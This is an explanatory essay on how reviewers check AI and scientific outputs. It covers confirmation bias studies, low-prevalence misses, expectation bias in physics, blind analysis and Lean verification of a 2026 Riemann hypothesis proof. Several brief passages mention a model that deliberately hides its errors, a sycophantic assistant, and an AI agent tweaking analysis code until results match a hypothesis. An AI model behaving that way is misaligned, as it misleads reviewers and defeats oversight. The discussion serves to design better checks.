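Edwards and Smith partly defend the people in these experiments, arguing that looking for a fallacy takes effort and that an argument is more likely to contain one if its conclusion seems improbable. Similar reasoning supports checking a summary that says revenue tripled.

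A similar defence applies to Koehler's scientists. In an invented example, a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that telepathy is real, and a believer thinks the chance is 95%. Both start out thinking that a study is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run study gives a positive result 80% of the time if telepathy is real and 5% of the time if it isn't, while a badly run one gives a positive result half the time either way. If the study reports a positive result, the sceptic should conclude that there is a 15% chance it was well run, and the believer that there is a 60% chance. After a negative result, the figures would be 65% for the sceptic and 32% for the believer.

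Both would be applying Bayes' rule correctly, yet each would think better of a study that agreed with them. The sceptic's opinion of the study would also depend more on its result, as it did in Koehler's survey. So the survey alone can't show that either side was biased.

But the defence gets weaker as people learn more about the methods. If the report had already convinced the sceptic that the study was 95% likely to be well run, a positive result should reduce that only to 77%. Koehler's scientists had descriptions of the methods, so the result should have influenced them less than someone who had read only a headline.

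The sceptic can also mistakenly count the same doubt twice. With the original numbers, a positive result should raise the probability that telepathy is real from 5% to about 11%. If the sceptic first lowers the chance that the study was well run from 50% to 15% because telepathy is improbable, the same result raises the probability only to about 6%. The sceptic has then used the improbability of telepathy both to discredit the study and to set the 5% starting probability. A reviewer can make the same mistake with a surprising summary by deciding that the assistant is unreliable because a figure is unlikely, and then rejecting the figure both for being unlikely and for coming from an unreliable assistant.

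Edwards and Smith don't claim that all their participants' behaviour was rational. The defence of that behaviour assumes that people had good reasons for their original beliefs, which is doubtful for many opinions about abortion or the death penalty. Repeating an objection also doesn't make it stronger.

### People checking a model that is usually right

The older experiments used arguments and studies written by people. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used claims from language models, and participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The paper reports two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers and was chosen to be hard for non-specialists.

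In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. For each one, they wrote down their answer and how likely they thought it was to be right, chatted with the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Before the chat, half of the participants also read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer.

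Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% of the time after it. Accepting the model's original answer every time would have scored 75%, significantly better than they did. For every 100 participants, the model gave 300 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Based on the paper's figures, participants rejected an estimated 38 of the wrong answers and 53 of the right ones. They were much more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, but rejecting right answers put them below 75% because right answers were three times as common.

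Participants who rejected a wrong answer had not always caught the error themselves. The researchers read all 72 conversations in which someone answered correctly after the model originally got the question wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, looked it up elsewhere against the rules or apparently clicked the wrong option. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several questions. Those 40 cases were about one in five of the questions the model originally got wrong.

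Reading arguments for both answers made people less inclined to follow the model. On average, someone who started out 50% sure of the model's answer would have ended up about 74% sure after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. Overall, accuracy did not improve significantly more with the arguments than without them. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, people who read the arguments were more often right when the model was wrong, with no matching loss when it was right. This is promising, but people who read both arguments were worse at judging how likely their answers were to be correct. The other group's confidence looked well judged because they had mostly trusted a model that was mostly right.

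These participants had about seven minutes per question and no outside sources, so the second experiment made checking much easier. Its participants were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, they read the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online while recording their screens. Half also got a list of things to look up, written by the same model.

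People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which wasn't a significant difference. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert. Both groups did about as well as if they had accepted all the model's answers, which were right 75% of the time. They had spent roughly 1,700 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question.

The researchers also asked participants how confident they were before reading the model's answer, after reading it and after doing the research. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. The research therefore provided some useful information, but not enough to undo the model's influence. The same pattern appeared among people who earned $15 for each correct answer.

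Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. That is plausible, because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. A reviewer who confirmed five facts in the ferry company's summary might feel surer that revenue rose 56%, even though none of the five concerned the length of the financial year. Alternatively, the easily found sources may have been misleading on the questions the model got wrong, in which case an unbiased researcher would also have become more confident in the wrong answer.

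Results from a small extra group help in comparing the explanations but can't settle which is right. Ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and were right 73% of the time. Two of them answered 90% and 88% of the questions correctly, better than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Two others scored only 50% and 58%. With ten people, the high scores could be due to luck or unusual skill, but they suggest that some people could have found many of the model's errors by working independently.

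Independent work would also make agreement more informative. If people who are right 73% of the time and a model that is right 75% of the time made independent errors, they would agree on about 62% of two-option questions, and their shared answer would be right 89% of the time. The firm could concentrate its checking on the 38% where they disagreed. People and models probably find some of the same questions hard, so the benefit would be smaller in practice. Reading the model's answer first may remove much of that benefit, because the reviewer's answer then partly copies the model's.

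Both experiments used OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the paper is inconsistent about which one produced some of the first experiment's material. Much better models are now available, so the results don't show how often people would catch a current model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues expect that looking for contradictions, which helped many of their successful participants, would be less useful against a model that is consistent or deliberately hides its errors.

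Other evidence supports the general finding that people often fail to improve on a good model. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. They also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment on factual questions and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. These people may have talked themselves out of right answers, or they may have asked more about the hardest questions.

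### When the AI agrees with the reviewer

Some recent experiments found that professionals accept an AI's advice more readily when it matches their own first judgement, as we would expect if people are too easily satisfied by results they expected. *Confirmation Bias in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgements. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach et al., 2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. The experts tended to stay closer to the AI's advice when it repeated their own mistake. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect, although one might have expected the opposite.

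These findings are about acceptance, which differs from checking and from accuracy. An expert who accepts advice that matches her own judgment may have checked it carefully, and accepting it is often sensible. In an invented example, a reviewer and an AI each judge whether 100 loan files contain a forgery, and the reviewer is right on 80 files and the AI on 90. If half of the AI's 10 errors are on files that the reviewer also gets wrong, they agree on 80 files and are both right on 75 of them. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, so the reviewer gains by trusting their shared answer. But if she checks only the files on which they disagree, she misses half of the AI's errors.

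Those five errors are hard to find because they match what she already thinks. If the AI were sycophantic, meaning that it tended to adopt its users' opinions, it would agree with her more often and she would check even less. Her accuracy could fall even though she accepted only outputs that seemed right to her.

In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues propose a different explanation, that people accept bad advice because they ignore base rates. On this account, users mistake a system's known reliability for the chance that its current suggestion is right. They would think a flag from the forgery program described earlier was 98% likely to be right, when the true figure was under 5%.

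This would make people accept surprising outputs too easily, whereas scepticism in the older experiments made participants too reluctant to accept unwelcome conclusions. Both can happen, because someone with strong opinions about abortion has a belief to defend, while someone reading the 300th loan file of the week may not know how common forgeries are. Mikhaylova and colleagues' proposal therefore seems more relevant to a reviewer who knows little about the subject.

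They suggest asking users to estimate the probability of the outcome before showing them the AI's suggestion, and then calculating how far the suggestion should change their estimate. They distinguish this from asking how confident users are in a decision. Unreliable evidence makes people less confident, but it doesn't reliably move their predictions towards the base rate. Earlier work they review found that users' confidence tends to follow the AI's, so a firm that used reviewers' confidence to trigger checks could miss the errors that the AI presents most confidently.

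Mikhaylova and colleagues had not yet tested their design. Previous studies found that asking people for a first judgement before showing them the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, but can also make them reject too much good advice. Recchia and colleagues asked for one in both of their experiments, and participants still accepted many wrong answers. Having reviewers research the question properly before they see the AI's answer may help more, but that takes about as long as doing the job without the AI.

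### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even an impartial reviewer has trouble spotting errors in ordinary-looking outputs, because so few of them are wrong. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a target in cluttered pictures. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

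Some of these misses were slips. People who keep answering "no" get into a rhythm and can press the button before they have taken in what they saw. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that a correction button didn't solve the problem in harder searches that resembled baggage screening. People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and they need stronger evidence before they report one.

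The effect also occurs among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

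Needing more evidence for something rare is sensible up to a point, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

The low-prevalence effect could change which outputs are worth checking. Of the firm's 980 ordinary-looking summaries, 3% are wrong. Checking one costs $20 and would save $27 on average if reviewers caught every error. If they missed 7% of the errors, a check would save about $25 and still be worthwhile. If they missed 30%, it would save just under $19, and the firm would lose money. Half of the 20 surprising summaries are wrong, so reviewers would find errors there often enough to stay alert. These miss rates come from picture searches, so the example is only an illustration, but it shows how the effect can strengthen the financial case for surprise-triggered checking while making errors in ordinary-looking outputs even more likely to be missed.

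It also makes a low error count less reassuring. If the reviewers read all 980 summaries and found 20 errors, they would have missed one or two others at the lower miss rate and eight or nine at the higher one.

A firm could measure its reviewers' miss rate by adding summaries with known errors to the normal queue, as Evans and colleagues did. Airport screening software already inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. In picture-search experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback have also helped people keep finding rare targets. However, planted errors take up reviewing time, and the firm has to remove them all before anything goes to a client.

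### Review outside the laboratory

Researchers can count mistakes in these experiments only because they already know the correct answers. Reviewers at work usually don't know them, and sometimes nobody will for years. Mikhaylova and colleagues give the example of hiring a manager who should stay for at least three years. A firm that followed an AI's advice might not learn for years whether it had chosen well, and it would never learn how the rejected candidates would have done. It could still check whether its staff considered the base rate and the other evidence, but it couldn't count the errors they caught.

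The researchers also decided how often the AI would be wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, it was wrong a quarter of the time, and participants had been warned that it made mistakes. A reviewer whose assistant is wrong 3% of the time has less reason to be suspicious and less practice at finding errors. But she probably knows more about accounts than the participants knew about Lojban, and she may be able to ring the company. The experiments can't show which of these differences matters more, so we can't assume that her catch rate would resemble theirs.

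The participants in the second experiment also didn't choose what to check. The researchers asked them to spend about 20 minutes on every question, so the experiment measured how well people check when someone else has set aside the time. In a real office, reviewers might not check the 4% growth figure at all. A field study would have to record which outputs reviewers opened, how long they spent on each, and what a second reviewer found in a random sample of the ones they skipped. Without that sample, outputs that nobody checked would look the same in the firm's records as outputs with no errors.

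## What happens in science when only unexpected results are checked

If people check only unexpected results, the errors they miss will all agree with what they expected. Scientific records can become biased this way even when everyone is honest and every check is perfect.

Suppose a laboratory measures something 100 times. The true value is 12, but the scientists expect 10. Faults raise ten of the results by 2 and lower another ten by 2, so 80 results are 12, ten are 14 and ten are 10. The average is 12 because the faults cancel out.

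The scientists then check the 90 results that differ from 10. They find nothing wrong with 80 of them and correct the other ten from 14 to 12. They leave the ten 10s alone because those look right. This halves the number of errors but lowers the average from 12 to 11.8. If they had checked 50 results at random, they would also have removed about half of the errors, and the average would have stayed close to 12.

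Whether the selective checks helped depends on how people use the results. Someone who needs a single result now has a 90% chance of getting a correct one, up from 80%. But someone who needs the average of 100 results is worse off. Without checks, that average would typically miss the true value by about 0.09, because the faults wouldn't split exactly evenly. With selective checks, it would typically miss by about 0.21, and more measurements would hardly help because the remaining errors are all in the same direction. With these numbers, selective checking makes the average more accurate if there are fewer than 11 results and less accurate if there are more.

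The checked results also agree more closely with each other. Their standard deviation falls from about 0.9 to 0.6, so the laboratory would probably report a smaller uncertainty even though its answer is worse.

This problem does not arise if the scientists' expectation is right. If the true value were 10, they would check only the 20 faulty results and correct them all. Selective checking therefore works very well when people already know the answer, but it introduces a bias when their expectation is wrong. The investment firm could have the same problem if it used its assistant's summaries to estimate average growth in an industry. If reviewers wrongly expected 4% and checked only the summaries that reported something else, their estimate would be too close to 4%.

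### Measurements after Millikan

The best-known example of this bias comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, in *Cargo cult science*. Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron using charged oil drops, and got a slightly low answer because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, each later measurement was a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right value. Feynman thought that scientists who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a reason why it was wrong and found one, but "didn't look so hard" when their number was close to Millikan's.

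SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) tests this story against 17 published values. The table gives some of them, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Published by | Value | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | 1.5920 | 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | 1.5924 | 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | 1.5988 | 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | 1.6031 | 0.0010 |
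| 1935 | Bearden | 1.6023 | 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Kellström | 1.6071 | 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | 1.5850 | 0.0027 |
| 1939 | Dunnington | 1.6019 | 0.0001 |

These values stay near Millikan's until 1928, pass the modern value by 1931, and then lie on both sides of it, rather than rising gradually. One of the 1936 values is lower than Millikan's.

Wadlund's result fits Feynman's explanation best. He used X-rays instead of oil drops but got almost exactly Millikan's number, which is below the modern value by about four times Wadlund's stated uncertainty. Apart from a review article, SciPython finds only one other result from a different method that seems tied to Millikan's. That result, Bäcklin's from 1929, has an uncertainty wide enough to include the modern value.

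The list is incomplete, with nothing between 1917 and 1928. It also can't include numbers that scientists "corrected" or abandoned before publishing, which are the ones Feynman was talking about. He may be right that some physicists looked harder at high values, but these figures don't show the steady climb he described. Some agreement with Millikan would also be expected without any psychological bias, because anyone who repeated his experiment with the same wrong viscosity would tend to get the same wrong charge.

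### Other cases from physics

Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, describes several better-documented cases. The closest to the invented laboratory is from 1915, when Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. Their theory predicted a value of 1, and they got 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Around the same time, the American physicist Samuel Barnett independently got 2.0 and 2.3. After he heard about Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

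The historian Peter Galison suspects that Einstein and de Haas corrected the faults that made their value too high and left the ones that made it too low. If so, every correction they made could have been justified, just as the laboratory was right to correct each 14. But Galison is speculating, and Barnett's change of mind is probably stronger evidence that expectations mattered.

Arithmetic mistakes can survive in the same way. Nichols and Hull made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light, and their result agreed with James Clerk Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Other scientists later found that Nichols and Hull had used the wrong kind of logarithm in places and made several mistakes with units. After correction, the result was 10% away from the theory. Jeng thinks Nichols and Hull would have checked their calculations more carefully if the mistakes had spoiled the agreement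 instead of improving it.

Jeng chose these cases because expectations seemed to have affected them, so they can't show how common the problem is. He also includes one where he thinks a suspiciously good answer was just luck. Pierre-Simon Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound came within 2.5% of the measured value because two errors happened to cancel.

In 1978, Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 psychology studies in which human observers' records could be compared with those of machines. The studies covered about 140,000 observations by more than 300 people, and about two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis. This would happen if observers made equal numbers of errors for and against their hypothesis, then caught half of the errors against it and none of those in its favour. But they may have made more errors in its favour to begin with.

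Henrion and Fischhoff found that published measurements of physical constants usually varied more than their stated uncertainties implied. The exception was a ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, which should equal one if the calibrations were right. Those results were so close to one that the chance of such good agreement was only about 1 in 200. One exception among several constants could be a coincidence, but this was the only case where scientists knew the answer in advance.

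*Not Normal* (2016) found that physics measurements are more likely to agree if they came out around the same time. It suggests that prior expectations may keep some anomalous results unpublished, because researchers work hard to rule out mistakes before publishing such results, and editors and referees question them more closely. Measurements from the same period may also agree because scientists were using similar instruments and methods, so expectations may not explain all of the pattern.

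### How often results are unexpected

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied how scientists deal with surprises by recording their conversations at leading North American universities. Times Higher Education reported that more than half of the experiments in his recordings produced unexpected results. Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* gives the same figure for the scientists' data, and a share above 75% for some laboratories.

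Unexpected results also got more attention. The thesis *Use of Unexpected Findings* analysed four meetings at an immunology laboratory. Presenters reasoned more about unexpected findings than expected ones, and everyone at the meetings proposed more new hypotheses about the unexpected ones. This attention is partly a search for mistakes and partly how scientists make discoveries, so a laboratory that treated surprises only as possible errors could miss discoveries.

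If half of the results are surprising, checking only those doesn't save much effort, and it leaves the expected half unexamined. Dunbar's figures don't include how many of the expected results were wrong, and people are unlikely to find out in meetings where they mostly discuss the surprises.

### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

Checking a surprising result thoroughly can also work very well. OPERA, an experiment at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, detected neutrinos sent from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass easily through rock. Light would cover the distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011, the OPERA team announced that its neutrinos were arriving about 61 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would.

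The team estimated that the result was six standard deviations from the expected value. If the listed uncertainties were the only sources of error, chance would produce such an early arrival about once in a billion tries. But other experiments had provided very strong evidence for the speed limit, so an unlisted fault was a far more likely explanation than a failure of relativity.

The researchers spent months looking for a mistake that could explain why the neutrinos arrived early. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, describe how they measured the distance between the two sites to within 20 cm and had Swiss and German measurement institutes calibrate the link between the sites' clocks. They also compared neutrinos that arrived by day with those that arrived at night, and looked for differences between seasons. They found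 no explanation, so they published the result and asked other physicists to look for mistakes.

The team next checked how they had worked out when the neutrinos left CERN. The original pulses lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, so the team had to infer the departure times statistically. In October and November, CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, and the 20 usable neutrinos that OPERA recorded from them also arrived early. That ruled out a fault in the statistics. But as *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) points out, the test used the same faulty equipment as the original measurement, so it could not have found the real problem.

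In December, during CERN's winter shutdown, the team measured the timing system at Gran Sasso again. An 8.3 km optical fibre carried the time from a GPS receiver on the surface to OPERA's main clock underground. The signal was taking 73 nanoseconds longer than it had in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012, the researchers had traced the delay to a badly connected cable. Too little light was getting through, so the electronics took longer to register each signal. OPERA's clock therefore ran late, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive early. Reconnecting the cable removed the delay.

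OPERA also found that its clock was running fast by about one part in eight million. This made the neutrinos seem to arrive later than they did and hid part of the effect of the loose cable. Correcting only the cable would have changed the result from 61 nanoseconds early to about 12 nanoseconds late, which was close enough to the speed of light given the uncertainties. A team that only wanted to get rid of an embarrassing result could have stopped there. OPERA instead reported both faults together in February, although correcting the clock would make the neutrinos look faster. With both corrections, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of about 11.

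Independent evidence confirmed that the cable was to blame. In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) used 306 muons, particles from cosmic rays, that had passed through OPERA and then LVD, another detector about 160 m away. The recorded time between the two detectors should have stayed constant, but it changed by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in August 2008 and changed back in December 2011, when the OPERA team restored the connection. This check didn't use CERN's neutrinos or depend on the distance to Geneva, so it avoided most of the errors that might have affected the original result.

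CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* records how the episode ended. In March, a neighbouring experiment, ICARUS, which had its own timing system, reported that seven neutrinos from the previous year's short pulses had travelled at the speed of light. CERN sent a new beam in May, and in June all four neutrino experiments at Gran Sasso reported flight times consistent with the speed of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports that in OPERA's repeat measurement the neutrinos arrived only 0.6 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 3 nanoseconds.

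The extra checking was worthwhile, but the cable had been loose for more than three years before anyone found it. If the clock had been running even faster, the two faults could have cancelled out. OPERA would then have reported that neutrinos travel at the speed of light, and there would have been little reason to check the optical fibre.

### Blind analysis

Scientists can avoid favouring the results they expect by not looking at the results until they have finished checking. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a Nobel-winning physicist, called in *Nature* for researchers in more fields to adopt this method, known as blind analysis. Physicists already used it. It works like this:

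1. A computer program, or a colleague, alters the data in a way that hides the answer, for example by adding the same secret number to every measurement.
2. The analysts work on the altered data. They look for faults, decide which measurements to discard and debug their software.
3. They declare the analysis finished.
4. The program or colleague reveals the secret number, the analysts subtract it, and they report whatever is left.

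Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* stresses that blind analysis takes at least two parties, one to hide the answer and one to analyze the data. The analysts can still make mistakes or discard good data, but the effect on the answer can't be the reason.

Suppose a colleague in the invented laboratory secretly adds 3.7 to every result. The scientists now see 80 results of 15.7, 10 of 17.7 and 10 of 13.7. They no longer know which results match the 10 they expected, but they can see that 20 differ from the rest. If they check those 20, they correct every fault, and subtracting 3.7 gives the true value of 12. Before, they made 90 checks and still got the wrong average. They could have compared the results with each other without hiding anything, but then they might have been tempted to leave the 10s alone.

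William Fairbank's group was looking for free quarks, particles with a charge of one-third or two-thirds of an electron's. It measured the charges of three small metal spheres as −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 electron charges, almost exactly what the theory predicted. Other experimenters couldn't find any free quarks, and some people suggested that the group's hopes had influenced its complicated calculations. Jeng reports that the group repeated the calculations with a random number added to the data. When the researchers removed the number, they got charges of +0.189 and +0.253, which didn't fit any major theory.

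However, blind analysis can't find a fault that affects all the data. OPERA's first analysis was itself blind. The team deliberately used out-of-date settings from 2006 and left out several corrections, so the neutrinos at first seemed to arrive 1,048.5 nanoseconds early, and nobody could tell from that figure whether they had travelled faster than light. The team applied the missing corrections, of 987.8 nanoseconds, only after completing the calibrations, and found that the neutrinos still seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds early. Blinding kept the researchers from adjusting their analysis to match the speed of light, but it couldn't reveal the loose cable, which they found only because the result surprised them.

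### Blinding a check on an AI output

The method suits AI outputs when a reviewer can judge how the system reached its answer without seeing the answer. In the earlier example of the ferry company, the assistant compared 18 months of accounts with 12. A program could hide the growth rate and show the reviewer only which documents, columns and periods the assistant had used. She would have a good chance of noticing that the periods didn't match. More importantly, she would be just as likely to notice at a company where the same mistake had produced an unremarkable growth rate of 4%.

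If she also needs to check the arithmetic, the program could multiply all of one year's figures by a secret number. The columns would still add up, but she couldn't work out the real growth rate. Someone else would have to compare the figures with the original filing, because she would see the real growth rate if she opened it.

Blinding may be even more useful when an AI system does the analysis. An AI agent that keeps debugging its code until the results agree with the hypothesis would make the mistake Feynman described, and it could try a hundred versions in an afternoon. In a drug trial, for example, a program could shuffle the labels showing which patients got the drug, let the agent write and test its code on the shuffled data, and then run the finished code once with the real labels. The real labels would have to be kept where the agent couldn't access them. Unpublished data would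 also be safer, since a model may have learned the results of a well-known trial during training.

For many other outputs, the answer can't be hidden. A reviewer can't judge whether a proof works without knowing what it is supposed to prove, and an editor can't assess an essay's argument without reading its conclusion. Part of the check can sometimes still be blind. For example, someone can compare quotations with their sources without knowing which side of the argument they support. Blinding also doesn't help a firm choose which of its 1,000 summaries to check, so it can't replace random checks.

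## Cases of surprising AI proofs and ordinary-looking false citations

A reviewer needs to know what a proof is supposed to prove, but a computer program can check almost everything else about it. In November 2026, such programs took about a day to check one of the most surprising outputs any AI system has produced. By contrast, lawyers have filed documents citing court cases that an AI system invented, although anyone could have looked those cases up in a few minutes.

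The surprising output was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (inputs where the function equals zero) determine how prime numbers are distributed. Some of the zeros are negative even integers. According to the hypothesis, all the others are complex numbers with a real part of 1/2. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution, as it has for six other "Millennium Prize" problems.

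On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof. The proof also covered the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards a promising approach, after which Claude "far outpaced" him, and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved. By his timeline, the work took about six weeks.

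### How surprising the proof was

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that year. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, collects earlier forecasts. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement. Asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

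The proof would have been less surprising when judged against other expectations. One man had bet $200 at even odds in December 2024 that a proof would appear by the end of 2026. Anyone who had read Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) in August also had some warning, because Claude, while trying and failing to prove the hypothesis, had improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it.

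The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct before the Lean community had confirmed it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. If he had started from Claude's 0.05%, he would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 98,000 to reach 98%. Files on a website could be evidence that strong because a false claim would hardly ever come in this form. A respected number theorist would have had to stake his reputation on code that strangers could test by the next day.

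Less careful claims of a Lean proof are much weaker evidence. In May 2025, González (2025) announced *MENTA v6* on Lean Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, saying he had formalised a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, another member pointed to a line in the code labelled as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function. Someone else who claimed a proof admitted there that he had rushed out his first version and treated it more like a sketch than a finished formalisation.

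A placeholder can make a proof worthless even if every step is valid. Suppose someone defines "zeta" as a function that always equals 1. This function has no zeros, so it is trivially true that all its zeros have a real part of 1/2. Lean would accept a proof of that, but the proof would not establish anything about Riemann's function.

### What people checked in a day

Formal verification in Lean starts with a file containing definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Lean turns the proof into a long series of small steps, and a short program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Someone who can't prove a step can type "sorry" in its place or add the missing claim as an axiom, so reviewers also need to list everything the theorem assumes.

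On 21 November, the day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, issued a joint statement with the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib, a shared library of formal definitions and theorems. They declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified that both the proof and the statement being proved were correct (Mint, 2026). TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people had independently built the library and obtained the same proof file.

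In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, published a record of the checks he ran. The table combines his checks with the community's.

| What could have been wrong | How people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow from earlier ones | Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and replayed them through Lean's kernel | No errors |
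| The proof assumes something unproved | He listed the axioms that the theorems depend on | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Lean's kernel has a bug | He and others ran kernels that programmers had written separately | These kernels accepted the proof |
| Malicious code in the files interferes with the check | The community checked an inert export, a copy of the proof that can't run as a program | The checkers accepted it |
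| The theorem isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Two tools compared it with the statement in Mathlib | The statements matched |

Running several kernels is much better than running one kernel several times. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, like any software, but that kernels written in different languages are unlikely to share the same bug. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

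Rubinstein ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. The results came from the kernels rather than from Claude's opinion, which would have been a worrying basis for them. He published his scripts so that anybody could repeat the checks without Claude.

The joint statement came out before all the checks had finished. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public log, and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported that on 22 November Lean's own kernel was still rechecking his full export of the proof. The independent checks that had finished by then had found no errors.

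In Sutherland's tests, con-leche accepted the proof in about 3 minutes and another kernel, nanoda, took about 28, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Compiling the original files took about 21 hours on a powerful cloud computer. That is still very little effort for a claim of this importance. Wrongly rejecting a correct proof would have been a great loss, so the check would have been worth running even if the claim had probably been false.

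### Checking the statement

Every kernel checks the theorem stated in the file, which may not be the theorem people care about. If the formal statement were wrong, every kernel could accept the proof and every reader could still be misled. Running more kernels repeats a check that can't detect this fault, so the solution is again to use a different kind of check.

For the Riemann hypothesis, much of this work was already done. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so neither he nor Claude could have chosen a definition that made the problem easier. The comparison tools only had to check that his theorem matched the statement in Mathlib.

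Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If the theorem had accidentally been weaker than the hypothesis, it would probably not have been enough to derive them. Rubinstein published the five main theorems exactly as they appear in Lean and explained what each one means. A number theorist who distrusts all the tools can read those five statements and the definitions behind them instead of 17 million lines.

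Formal verification therefore makes it easy to check the steps of a proof thoroughly. People mainly have to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim, and they can reuse that work. Once experts agree that Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, they don't have to settle the question again for the next claimed proof.

Lean users had already raised this concern in a December 2025 discussion on Lean Zulip (2025). One member wanted the community to test Comparator, a tool for comparing theorems with their intended statements, so that it would be ready when somebody needed it, and to think seriously about how to specify famous theorems in advance. Another recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, the community immediately thought of many ways to cheat it.

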